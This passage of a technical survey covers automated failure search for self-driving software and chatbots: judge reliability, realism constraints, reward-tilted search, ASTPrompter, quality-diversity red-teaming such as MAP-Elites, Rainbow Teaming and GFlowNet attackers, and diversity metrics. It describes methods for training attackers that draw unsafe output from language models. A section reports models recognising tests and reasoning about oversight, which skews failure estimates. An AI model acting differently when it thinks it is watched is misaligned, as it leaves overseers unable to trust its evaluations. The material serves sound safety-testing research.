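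Agreement between judges is therefore reassuring only if they are unlikely to share errors. The curiosity-driven study compared its main classifier with two others on replies from another chatbot, Dolly. The main classifier's scores correlated with theirs at 0.95 and 0.92, and the researchers concluded that the search had not overfitted to one classifier. However, one of the two was ToxiGen, the classifier from the cat example. The researchers also reported that GPT-4 agreed with 71% of the main classifier's toxic verdicts, but the paper's table of matches and mismatches implies only 53%. Either figure leaves a large share of the reported failures in doubt. A second judge also helps little once the search uses its verdicts, because the search can then optimize for both.

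Human review of a sample is more trustworthy, and it works well for estimating false alarms. If people label a random 200 of the 1,100 flagged answers and find that 9% are truly bad, the full set probably contains about 55 to 145 real failures. *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes a similar correction by multiplying the success rate by the share of flagged answers that people confirm. This share varies with the attack and the model, so testers need a new sample for each combination. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and attack.

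Human review is much less efficient at finding failures that the judge missed. If people read 300 of the 99,000 unflagged answers in the example and find nothing wrong, up to 1% of the rest, or about 990 answers, could still be failures at 95% confidence. That is nearly ten times as many as the judge found. Human labels also depend on how failure is defined. The labellers in the audit assessed whether a model was trying to comply, so faulty instructions for a weapon could count as harmful even if they would never work.

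*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers for each harmful behaviour instead of relying on one. It also offers a set of behaviours that judges assess more consistently. Testing only those behaviours makes the result more reliable but leaves out the ones that are hard to judge, such as subtle propaganda.

Engineers can check a driving failure by replaying the scenario in a more detailed simulator, in several simulators or on a closed road. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three of the simulators it uses. This removes failures that come from a quirk of one simulator. It may also remove real failures if only one simulator is detailed enough to reproduce the conditions that cause them. A false failure may still count as valid if all three simulators share the simplification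 that causes it.

Replay is also less repeatable than the simple crosswalk simulation suggests. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a finding by Osikowicz and colleagues that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA may give different results from run to run. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and parallel processes among the possible causes. A collision that does not recur on a single replay may therefore still be real, so engineers have to run the scenario several times and estimate the probability of failure, as they would for a prompt. Replay also covers only the failures that the search reported, so nobody will replay a run in which the first simulator failed to register that a car had knocked over a bicycle.

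## Keeping the discovered failures realistic

A failure can pass every check on the judge and the simulator and still come from an input that will never occur in use. Searches that reward only collisions are prone to this. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, describe earlier methods that made a vehicle spin in place or take a physically impossible turn to hit the car under test. The equivalent in text is the unreadable string of tokens that gradient methods often produce. Researchers therefore build realism into the search, but they use the word for three different properties, only one of which concerns how often a failure will happen.

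### Possible, plausible and frequent

An input is possible if it can physically occur. A car cannot drive through a building, and a pedestrian cannot run at 60 km/h. This requirement excludes almost no text, since a user can paste any string into a chat window. An input is plausible if it resembles ordinary inputs, such as a car moving the way people drive or a sentence that a person would write. An input is frequent if it occurs often when the system is in use, and only this property corresponds to the exposure model $p(x)$.

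An input can be possible and plausible without being frequent. Some of the generated driving scenarios in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) have another vehicle turn around in front of the car under test. Any car can do this, and some drivers do. It might happen once in a hundred trips or once in a hundred thousand, depending on the city and the road, and the shape of the path doesn't show which.

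In text, a grammatical message can be less realistic than a misspelled one. Hardly anybody would open a chatbot conversation with "The committee will review the minutes of the previous meeting," but people probably often send messages like "wat time dose the game start". Exact wordings seldom repeat, so it makes more sense to ask how common a kind of message is than how common one exact message is.

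### Traffic models as constraints

The simplest constraint in driving is a hard physical limit. Many programs use the bicycle model, which treats a car as one front wheel and one rear wheel and calculates its path from acceleration and steering. The model prevents sideways jumps, but it still allows a driver to swerve deliberately into oncoming traffic.

STRIVE, a program by Rempe and colleagues, adds a learned model of traffic to the bicycle model. They trained a neural network on recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset to predict each vehicle's next six seconds of movement from the previous two. The network represents each vehicle's future as a short list of numbers and estimates how typical each list is. The search changes these lists instead of the paths themselves. The network then turns the lists into accelerations, and the bicycle model turns the accelerations into paths. The search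 tries to make another vehicle hit the car under test. It penalizes untypical lists, departures from the recorded scene, and movements that make the other vehicles hit each other or leave the road.

Against a driving program that follows fixed rules, STRIVE caused a collision in 27.4% of scenes, compared with 1.2% before it changed them. For 86.8% of these collisions, a second optimisation found a path the car could have taken to escape. Against a car that replayed its recorded path, the attacking vehicle's average acceleration was 0.98 m/s² with STRIVE and 2.00 m/s² with a baseline that used the bicycle model but no traffic model. Its negative log-likelihood, where lower means more typical, was 323 with STRIVE and 963 with the baseline. The acceleration figures are better evidence of realism, because the likelihoods come from the same traffic model that guides STRIVE.

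The traffic model constrains the attacking vehicle much less than the others. Recorded traffic contained no collisions, so a strong penalty for unusual movement made them hard to produce. Rempe and colleagues therefore reduced the penalty almost to zero for whichever vehicle was closest to hitting the car. Little more than the bicycle model restrains that vehicle, while the others still drive like people in the recordings. The mix of collision types also reflects the car's weaknesses. Head-on collisions were the most common, which the researchers attribute to driving programs that either could not change lanes or did not react at all.

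Frequency matters to an engineer because tuning a program to handle generated scenes can make it worse in ordinary ones. When the researchers retuned the rule-based program on both kinds of scene together, its collision rate fell from 68.6% to 51.4% on generated scenes but rose from 4.6% to 6.0% on ordinary ones. By these figures, the change reduces collisions overall only if more than about 7.5% of situations on the road resemble the generated scenes. An engineer can't tell whether such situations are that common just from how realistic the scenes look. The researchers avoided this trade-off by giving the program a second group of settings, which it switches to when the surrounding traffic looks dangerous.

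Nie and colleagues treat possibility and plausibility separately. Their program, SAGE, starts with a pretrained model of vehicle movement and generates a group of candidate paths for each scene. It then learns from pairs of paths, in which a path that fits the map always ranks above one that does not, however dangerous the other path is. If both fit the map, the one with the better balance of danger and realistic movement ranks higher. The researchers trained one version that favours danger and one that favours realism, and testers can blend the two to set the balance they want.

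With the car replaying its recorded path, 16% of SAGE's scenarios caused a collision at the realistic end of the scale, 50% in the middle and 76% at the dangerous end. The penalty for unrealistic behaviour rose from 0.33 to 0.48 to 1.43. An older method, CAT, caused collisions in 95% of scenarios with a penalty of 8.94. A collision rate is therefore hard to interpret without the realism setting. The map rule is applied during training but isn't used to filter the output, and slightly under 90% of the paths complied with it.

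As a group, SAGE's scenarios differed more from recorded traffic than those of some competing methods, for example in their speeds. Nie and colleagues suggest that this is because SAGE finds coherent but "statistically rare" situations. That may be true of its dangerous scenarios, but it cannot fully explain the difference, because the gap in speed was largest at the realistic end. The collection does not represent traffic, even where each path looks sensible.

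More recent methods face the same trade-off. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes it as a recurring tension in which searching only for danger produces unrealistic behaviour, while strict realism makes failures harder to find. *CrashDiffuser* (2026) reports that, to hit a car that reacts, a vehicle often has to accelerate, brake or steer harder than vehicles do in ordinary traffic.

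### What a reference model does to the search

In text, researchers usually keep a search plausible with the kind of penalty that held the question writer of Perez and colleagues close to its starting point. In general form, let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference distribution, $r(x)$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The search then looks for the distribution $q$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right]
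=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}\right].$$

The right-hand side is largest when $q$ has the same shape as the denominator, which gives

$$q(x)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta\big).$$

This is the reference distribution tilted towards high rewards. SAGE's training loss belongs to the same family.

Now let $r(x)$ be 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else. Every failure gains the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, so the failures keep their proportions to each other and only the balance between failures and safe inputs changes. Suppose one input in 10,000 fails under the reference model. With $\beta=0.2$, failures make up 1.5% of the tilted distribution. With $\beta=0.1$ they make up 69%, and with $\beta=0.05$ more than 99.99%. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the safe inputs vanish:

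$$q(x)\;\to\;\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\mathbb{1}\{x\in F\}}{p_{\text{ref}}(F)}=p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid\text{failure}).$$

This is the distribution of inputs given failure, with the reference model in place of the exposure model. In principle, a red-teaming program with a strict pass-or-fail reward and a small $\beta$ would return each failure in proportion to how often it occurs in real use, as long as $p_{\text{ref}}$ described that use.

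The result depends on the reward having only two values, but most searches use a graded score. If a judge rates one failure 1.0 and another 0.9, then at $\beta=0.01$ the tilt multiplies the first's probability relative to the second's by about 22,000, and as $\beta$ shrinks further the search concentrates on whatever the judge rates highest. A graded score thus helps the search find failures but distorts their proportions. For a chatbot with random answers, this distortion can in theory be avoided by using the logarithm of the elicitation probability as the reward and setting $\beta$ to 1. The tilted distribution is then exactly the distribution of prompts given failure.

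Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, aimed at the same distribution in driving. They tested a commercial truck planner in a scenario where another vehicle cuts in, and added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. They compared adaptive stress testing with the diffusion method of Delecki and colleagues.

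| Method | Runs | Share with a collision | Average log-probability of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | 0% | no collisions |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion method | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Adaptive stress testing found collisions far more often, but those collisions were much less likely, even though its reward includes the log-probability. Warner and colleagues noticed that it pushed the perceived position to the right before the collision, although only an error to the left was necessary. Including a likelihood term in the reward therefore does not guarantee that the search will find likely failures.

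The researchers also assumed the sensor errors rather than measuring them. They used bell curves that widen with distance, with a standard deviation of 2 metres along the road for a vehicle 50 metres ahead. They treat these as the largest errors that a safety specification would allow, so a sensor that meets the specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This is a sensible way to test without an exposure model, but it doesn't show how often any failure would occur. The model also draws an independent error at each time step, so an average error of one standard deviation over 100 steps would practically never occur, although a misaligned sensor could produce it on every trip.

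### ASTPrompter

Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, carried adaptive stress testing over to language models. Their aim was to find text that leads a model to write something unsafe and that the model also considers likely. They measured likelihood by perplexity, which for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model's uncertainty about each token was, on average, the same as in a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

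The system under test, which the researchers call the defender, was Llama 3.1 8B in its untuned form. An untuned model has learned only to continue text and has had no training as a chatbot. The attacker began as a copy of the same model. Each run starts with a harmless comment $s$ from Reddit. The attacker adds a continuation $a$, the defender continues from there with $s'$, and the attacker receives the reward

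$$R=w_1\,u(s')+w_2\,u(a,s')+\frac{\gamma}{n}\,\log p_{\text{defender}}(a\mid s).$$

Here $u$ is the probability of unsafe content according to the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights, and $n$ is the number of tokens in $a$. The first term scores the defender's text alone, and the second scores both texts together to catch texts that are harmless separately but unsafe in combination. The last term favours continuations with low perplexity, and $\gamma$ sets its weight.

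This last term differs from the log-probability in adaptive stress testing because it is divided by length. For example, a 20-token continuation with an average log-probability of −3.5 per token gets a higher reward than a 5-token continuation with an average of −4. But their total log-probabilities are −70 and −20, so the defender is far more likely to write the shorter one. Like the distance penalty in the crosswalk test, the term can rank two failures in the wrong order.

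For training, the attacker writes two continuations of each starting comment, and the defender responds to both. The program ranks the pair by reward, then starts the next turn from each of the two exchanges, so three turns produce one, two and four pairs respectively. Identity preference optimization then adjusts the attacker to make the better continuation in each pair more probable relative to a reference model, and the program collects new pairs with the improved attacker. The method has its own $\beta$ to limit drift from the reference, but the researchers set it to 0.01, which allows large changes. Most of the pressure towards ordinary wording therefore presumably comes from the perplexity term.

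Hardy and colleagues drew the Reddit comments from a set of 3,103, with 60% for training, 10% for development and 30% for testing. They removed any comment that Llama Guard rated as more likely to be unsafe than safe. They compared their attacker with four alternatives: an untuned copy of Llama; a copy trained on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that can lead to toxic continuations; AdvPrompter, an earlier method that trains an attacker on its own successes; and BAD, a set of prompts that people wrote to provoke chatbots.

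| Source of the text | Average log-perplexity | Defender's text unsafe | Both texts together unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 3.67 | 39.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained on RealToxicityPrompts | 3.53 | 7.4% | 19.0% |
| Untuned Llama | 3.07 | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| AdvPrompter | 4.42 | 5.7% | 13.0% |
| BAD (human-written) | 4.28 | 3.0% | 2.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, ASTPrompter's success rate is 5.1 times higher and its inputs are 2.1 times more likely, but these figures come from comparisons with different competitors. The success rate is about five times that of the strongest competitor, the model trained on RealToxicityPrompts, but that model's text was more likely than ASTPrompter's. The factor of 2.1 matches the gap to AdvPrompter and applies to each token, so over 20 tokens it would compound to a factor of about 3 million. By the same arithmetic, 20 tokens from ASTPrompter would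 be about 160,000 times less likely than 20 tokens from untuned Llama, so the paper's statement that the attack causes "almost no change" to perplexity understates the change.

The gain in success is large enough to be convincing as a result about search, although it comes from a single training run and Llama Guard was used for both the reward and the final evaluation. Varying $\gamma$ produced the expected trade-off between more unsafe text and lower perplexity. The attacker usually steered towards politics, sex or profanity. It also worked on models it had not trained against, and the results depended almost entirely on which attacker was used. An attacker built from Mistral 7B achieved average unsafety scores of 0.66 to 0.76 against all four models tested, while one built from the much smaller TinyLlama never scored above 0.07. Much of this is probably because untuned models tend to continue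 in the style of the preceding text.

Hardy and colleagues argue that low-perplexity attacks are more likely to arise in harmless everyday use, but their likelihood, $p_{\text{defender}}(a\mid s)$, is the probability that the defender itself would write the text when continuing a Reddit comment. That is a reasonable exposure model for an untuned language model that runs without a user. It does not measure how likely a prompt is to arise in a chat product, where a user writes the prompt and the model's probability for it does not affect whether the user sends it.

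The BAD prompts are the only ones in the comparison written by people, yet the defender assigned them a per-token probability about 3.3 times lower than that of the untuned Llama's text, which no user has any reason to type. The sampling settings widened this gap by restricting the models to their more probable tokens.

The low-perplexity texts are useful for training, which is what Hardy and colleagues intended them for. After GPT-2, an older model, learned to avoid continuations like the attacker's, the unsafety score of its own text fell by roughly half. A tester could replace $p_{\text{defender}}$ with a model trained on real users' messages. The same procedure would then favour prompts that users are more likely to send, to the extent that the model is accurate.

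### When the model recognises a test

A language model may infer from a conversation that someone is testing it, and then behave differently than it would with a real user. Driving programs can also react to flaws in a simulation, such as unnatural camera images, but they do not reason about what an examiner wants. A test of a language model can therefore be possible, plausible and about a frequent topic, and still give the wrong failure rate.

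*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily a model can tell different tests from real use. Its deployment simulation takes real ChatGPT conversations, removes the last answer and has a model write a new one, mainly to forecast how often an unreleased model will misbehave. GPT-5.2 wrote the answers in simulated conversations, real ones and a range of traditional tests. A separate instance of GPT-5.2 read each conversation and judged whether it was a test or real use. Other monitors searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for any reasoning about oversight, which the researchers call metagaming.

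| Measure | Traditional tests | Simulated deployment | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the conversation a test | 98.9–100% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic | 0.018% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.84–76.0% | within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic | 0.12% |

The 5.1% comes from OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same work. The detector relied largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or requests to create a file called solution.py. Its false alarms in real traffic mostly involved users trying out the model or seeking help with school assignments. The low rate for simulated deployment is unsurprising, since everything before the last answer is a real conversation.

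The detector's near-perfect score shows that GPT-5.2 can tell tests from real use when asked, but not that it does so unprompted. The rates from the model's own reasoning are closer to what testers worry about, and they are lower but show the same contrast. The traditional tests covered scheming, cheating on tasks, programming and mathematics, and none used prompts from an automated search. A single question from a program such as EvoTox has fewer clues in its format than a programming task, so it may be harder to recognise as a test. But searches often end up with strange requests, which could make them easier to recognise.

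Recognition can also bias failure estimates that use importance weights. A model's answer depends only on its input and on chance, so the same full input leads to failure equally often in a test and in real use. If testers could weight each exact input, they would give recognisable tests almost no weight, because real users hardly ever produce them. In practice, testers can only weight groups of inputs, such as all conversations about money. Suppose a model gives reckless financial advice in 2% of real conversations about money but in only 0.2% of test-like conversations about it. A tester who multiplies the lower rate by the share of real conversations that are about money will underestimate the failures tenfold, even if that share is exactly right. The tester could also overestimate failures if the model treats an artificial scenario as fiction and plays along.

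## Finding many different failures and measuring their diversity

Maximising a single score does not reward a search for finding a second kind of failure. Suppose one prompt scores 0.97 and a hundred unrelated prompts each score 0.95. An attacker that spreads its attempts over all of them averages about 0.95, while one that repeats the best prompt averages 0.97. The repeated questions about invisibility and the 25 near-identical failures at the crosswalk are therefore the expected result of maximising such a score.

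Reinforcement learning adds a second cause, because the attacker learns mainly from prompts it has written itself. Once a few prompts succeed, training makes them more frequent and other kinds rarer, until the attacker no longer learns whether the other kinds work. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* notes that a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model makes the prompts more varied, but much less effective if the starting model is bad at red-teaming.

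In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained an attacker against the small chatbot Gemma-2b-it using REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm. The attacker's prompts drew toxic answers 98.45% of the time, but the prompts were almost identical, so it had found roughly one failure. When tried on ten other models, the same prompts succeeded 90.81% of the time against one and never against the other nine.

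### MAP-Elites step by step

Quality-diversity search keeps the best example found in each of many categories. Its best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015. Testers choose behaviour descriptors, the features used to sort test cases into categories. They divide each descriptor into ranges to form a grid called the archive, where each cell holds at most one test case.

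As a small example, suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian. The descriptors are the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, each divided into three ranges. The smaller the gap between the car and the pedestrian, the better the scenario is for the search.

The algorithm starts with a few random scenarios. In the first, the car travels at 50 km/h and the pedestrian at 4 km/h. The gap is 3.0 metres, and the scenario goes into the cell for medium car speed and slow walking. The second, at 55 and 3 km/h, belongs in the same cell and replaces the first because its gap is smaller, at 2.1 metres. A third, at 25 and 6 km/h, has a gap of 4.0 metres, and a fourth, at 70 and 12 km/h, has a gap of 0.8 metres. Each of these goes into its own cell.

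From then on, the algorithm repeatedly picks a stored scenario, mutates it, runs the new version and works out which cell it belongs in. It stores the new scenario there if the cell is empty, and otherwise keeps only the better of the two.

Suppose the algorithm picks the scenario at 70 and 12 km/h and changes the speeds to 58 and 11. The gap grows from 0.8 to 1.9 metres, but the new scenario belongs in an empty cell, so the algorithm keeps it. It then mutates this scenario to 57 and 9 km/h, which causes a collision and fills another empty cell. A mutation of the slow-walking scenario gives a gap of 2.6 metres, which is worse than the stored 2.1, so the algorithm discards it.

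| | Pedestrian below 5 km/h | Pedestrian 5–10 km/h | Pedestrian above 10 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car below 30 km/h | empty | 4.0 m | empty |
| Car 30–60 km/h | 2.1 m | collision | 1.9 m |
| Car above 60 km/h | empty | empty | 0.8 m |

A search that kept only the best scenario overall would have discarded the one with the 1.9-metre gap, because its parent came closer to a collision. Here, that scenario was a necessary step towards the collision. The archive therefore helps the search escape dead ends and makes its results more varied. However, the search also uses some of its budget on cells that may contain no failures.

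### Archives for driving programs and chatbots

*DeepHyperion* (2021) uses MAP-Elites to test deep-learning systems. It starts from a pool of valid inputs and looks for the worst misbehaviour in each cell of the grid. For an image classifier, the descriptors could be how bold and how discontinuous the image is, and the score could be the probability of a wrong label. For a lane-keeping program, the descriptors could be the number and sharpness of the bends in a road, and the score could be the car's distance from the centre of its lane.

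*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) applied the idea to red-teaming, with descriptors that include the category of harm and the style of the attack. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis with a chapter on the method, each iteration draws a stored prompt and a target cell, and a mutation operator rewrites the prompt to suit that cell. A preference model then helps decide which prompts to keep. The search in the crosswalk example mutates a scenario before finding which cell it belongs to, whereas a language model can rewrite a prompt for a chosen cell. The thesis argues that this works because a prompt that succeeds for one kind of crime often needs only small changes to succeed for another.

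One run can produce hundreds of prompts, but *Rainbow Teaming* acknowledges that the grid limits their number, that someone has to choose the descriptors in advance, and that the method needs a lot of computing power. The method is also less likely than simpler attacks to find a prompt that elicits one specific behaviour.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, train attackers instead of evolving individual prompts. Their grid crosses 14 categories of harm with 11 styles of attack, which makes 154 cells. Each attacker is told to write a prompt for a particular cell. Its reward is the product of three estimated probabilities: that the answer is unsafe, that the answer falls into the requested category of harm, and that the prompt has the requested style. An unsafe answer in the wrong category therefore gets little reward. Four attackers built on GPT-2 each specialise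 in some of the styles, and every 400 training steps the program reassigns the styles according to what each attacker has been producing. An archive that holds several prompts per cell supplies examples for further training.

In their main tests, Wang and colleagues attacked Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 5,000 training steps and five runs per method. They sorted the prompts into the grid and measured coverage, the share of cells filled, and the QD-score, the sum of the best scores across cells. Each cell's score is a probability, so the highest possible QD-score for the 154 cells is 154. The last column gives the average score per filled cell, which is the QD-score divided by the number of filled cells.

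| Source of prompts against Llama-3.1-8B | Coverage | QD-score | Average per filled cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompts from existing datasets | 11% | 6.6 | 0.39 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 32.1 | 0.52 |
| REINFORCE | 58% | 64.2 | 0.72 |
| GFlowNet method | 74% | 80.2 | 0.70 |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96% | 102.2 | 0.69 |

The new method's advantage over the other two trained attackers comes entirely from filling more cells, since its average per filled cell is slightly lower. Its average was also lower than theirs against Gemma, but higher against Qwen. Training took about 48 hours, compared with 112 for each of the other two, because the four attackers can train in parallel.

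The result is partly due to the set-up, because Wang and colleagues rewarded their attackers for reaching particular cells and then counted cells, whereas the rewards for REINFORCE and the GFlowNet method did not refer to the grid. The researchers checked whether the attackers had merely learned how the model that labelled the styles assigned its labels. When an independent model relabelled the styles, the QD-score against Llama fell from 102.2 to 96.2, still well above the GFlowNet method's 71.7. The harm-category labels still came from the classifier used in the reward.

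Coverage also has no minimum score, so a filled cell need not contain a failure. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) used a grid with six attack strategies, six text encodings and six ranges of prompt length. The targets were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a small coding model, Devstral-small-2. Populations of 30 prompts evolved for up to 30 generations, a maximum of about 900 tests per target, and filled 36 of the 216 cells.

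In the published procedure, the search keeps the first prompt that falls in an empty cell, even if the target model refuses it. The 180 empty cells are therefore combinations of features for which the search never produced a prompt, and they are not evidence of how the models would have responded. Some combinations may be impossible, since the strategy and encoding largely determine how long a prompt is. The highest scores were 0.8 for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, 0.4 for Claude and 1.0 for Devstral, which has no dedicated safety training. Mitra's judge mainly looked for refusal phrases, and every test used the same vague placeholder request, so a high score is weak evidence that an answer would have done harm. For Claude, every strategy peaked at 0.4, so the peak scores could not guide the search toward a better strategy.

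### Grouping prompts without a grid

*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) describes a program that groups similar prompts into "species" during the search. It mostly picks parents by species, so that one successful family does not dominate the search. The program uses no predefined descriptors, but it still needs a measure of similarity and a rule for forming groups from it.

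The paper tests two ways of measuring similarity between prompts and two rules for grouping them. One measure compares embeddings, and the other asks a language model whether each prompt implies the other. Under the leader rule, a prompt joins a group if it is close enough to the group's highest-scoring member. Under the chain rule, it can join by being close to another member, so prompts A and C may end up together because both resemble B, even if they don't resemble each other.

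Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both wrote the prompts and answered them. Each of the ten runs per configuration began with the same 50 seed questions and tested 2,000 prompts. OpenAI's moderation tool scored the answers for illicit content.

| Similarity | Grouping rule | Median number of groups | Median score of the 50 best prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Leader | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | Chain | 55 | 0.80 |
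| Implication | Leader | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Implication | Chain | 2 | 0.80 |
| None | None | none | 0.60 |

The runs varied too much to show that the chain rule scores higher than the leader rule. The number of groups also predicted the outcome poorly, since 2 groups did as well as 55. The configurations differed much more clearly in the topics of their best prompts. Among results scoring at least 0.9, the search with embeddings and chains had 21 groups on 20 topics, while the search with implication and chains had 70 ungrouped prompts on only seven topics. Of those 70 prompts, 34 descended from the same seed question. One run that the researchers examined contained paraphrases of two seeds. The 50 best prompts became more alike over time in every configuration, so grouping at most slowed the repetition.

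In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) vary the imagined author of the prompt. A language model rewrites seed prompts as a political strategist, a yoga instructor or another character might phrase them. Adding personas to RainbowPlus, a red-teaming program with a predefined grid, raised the success rate while keeping the prompts diverse, although the gain depended on the persona. Personas at least draw attention to who will use the system. But Deng and colleagues invented the personas or had their program generate them, and they warn that automated personas only approximate real people's perspectives.

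### Novelty rewards and sampling in proportion to reward

Testers can also change the reward instead of keeping an archive. In the curiosity-driven method, the attacker is trained to maximise the average of

$$R(y)-\beta\log\frac{q(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}-\lambda_E\log q(x)+\lambda_1B_1(x)+\lambda_2B_2(x).$$

$R(y)$ is the toxicity of the answer, and the next term is the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model. The term $-\log q(x)$ rewards randomness. Rewarding randomness alone increased coverage only slightly, because an attacker can be fairly random while choosing among a few dissimilar prompts. The novelty rewards are $B_1$, which falls with every word sequence that a prompt shares with earlier ones, and $B_2$, which falls with the similarity of their embeddings. The reward for a successful prompt therefore shrinks each time the attacker repeats it, until a new prompt brings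 a larger reward.

In a test where GPT-2 continued film reviews, this method produced about as many toxic continuations as plain reinforcement learning, and its prompts were clearly more varied. On models trained to follow instructions, it also produced more toxic answers. A rival method that rewarded variety in the target's answers did less well, since a prompt can produce varied answers without being new itself.

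The novelty reward depends on everything the attacker has written so far, so the training objective keeps changing. No fixed distribution gives the expected frequency of each failure in the results, which makes the failures hard to weight afterwards.

Lee and colleagues give the attacker a fixed target. They use a GFlowNet (generative flow network), a method that trains a model to produce each item with a probability proportional to its reward. Their reward is

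$$R(x)=s(x)^{1/\beta}\;p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma},$$

where $s(x)$ is the judge's probability that the answer is toxic, as a geometric mean over several answers, and $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ measures how natural the prompt is. For each prompt, training reduces the error

$$\left(\log\frac{Z\,q(x)}{R(x)}\right)^2,$$

with $Z$ a constant that the program learns along the way. The error is zero when $q(x)=R(x)/Z$. Two equally good prompts should then come up equally often, and the best prompt comes up most often without crowding out the rest.

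This target has the same form as the tilted distribution that penalised reinforcement learning converges towards in theory. The GFlowNet attacker is trained differently, however. About half the time it learns from a store of earlier prompts, so it keeps learning about kinds of prompt that it has stopped generating.

The constant $\beta$ is hard to set. If it is too small, the attacker still concentrates on a few prompts, and if it is too large, the attacker mostly writes natural prompts that provoke nothing. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They collected every prompt from the first stage that was toxic and natural enough, and trained a fresh copy of the attacker to imitate them all equally. For one target, the second stage took about two hours, after about 42 hours of GFlowNet training.

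Against Gemma-2b-it, the success rate rose from 11.57% after the first stage to 85.16% after the second. On the ten other models, the final attacker succeeded between 22.94% and 77.16% of the time, so its prompts covered weaknesses that many models share. The second stage makes the failures harder to weight, because the attacker learns to imitate all the prompts equally and no longer samples them in proportion to reward. Testers can still calculate $q(x)$ for a given prompt, since the attacker is a language model.

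In the same experiments, the curiosity-driven method drew no toxic answers from Gemma-2b-it or Llama-2-7b-chat, although its developers had reported 196 successes against the latter. The judge probably explains some of the difference, since Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard for these models, and it may not count a remark about friendship with cats as harmful. The method's unsuccessful prompts were more diverse than the two-stage method's prompts, with an average cosine distance between embeddings of 0.85 compared with 0.68. A diversity figure is therefore of little use unless it covers only prompts that drew harmful answers.

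### Ten questions with one cause

Suppose an online shop accepts returns within 30 days, but its chatbot tells customers they have 60 because it relies on an outdated document. A search finds ten questions that draw the wrong answer:

- How long do I have to return a jacket?
- What is the deadline for sending back shoes?
- Can my sister get a refund after six weeks?
- I bought this kettle 40 days ago, too late?
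- Explain your returns policy.
- When does the refund window close?
- Do unwanted gifts need to go back quickly?
- Is day 45 okay for bringing something in?
- My parcel sat unopened for seven weeks. Any chance of money back?
- Tell me the last date you'd accept these boots.

Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences each text shares with the others, usually averaging over sequences of two to five words. Lower values mean more variety. No two of these questions share even a two-word sequence, so by this measure they look as varied as possible.

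Embedding distance is meant to measure differences in meaning. It is usually one minus the cosine similarity of two embeddings, averaged over all pairs. If every pair here had a similarity of 0.3, the average distance would be 0.7, slightly more than for the prompts of Lee and colleagues. An average can hide duplicates, since a set of ten prompts that each appear twice still has a large average distance if the ten differ from each other. Deng and colleagues therefore also report nearest-neighbour distances and how far each prompt has moved from its seed.

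The Vendi score turns similarities into an effective number of different items. For $n$ items, it takes the table of pairwise similarities, with ones on the diagonal, divides it by $n$ and finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the result. The score is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big),$$

which is 1 if all items are identical and $n$ if no two have anything in common. With every similarity at 0.3, the ten questions give one eigenvalue of 0.37 and nine of 0.07, and the score is about 7.7.

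| Measure | Result for the ten questions |
|---|---|
| Self-BLEU, two-word sequences | no overlap |
| Average embedding distance | 0.7 |
| Vendi score with embeddings | 7.7 out of 10 |
| Cells filled, grid of products and tone | several |
| Cells filled, grid of shop policies | 1 |
| Vendi score with "same cause" as the similarity | 1 |
| Clusters by cause | 1 |

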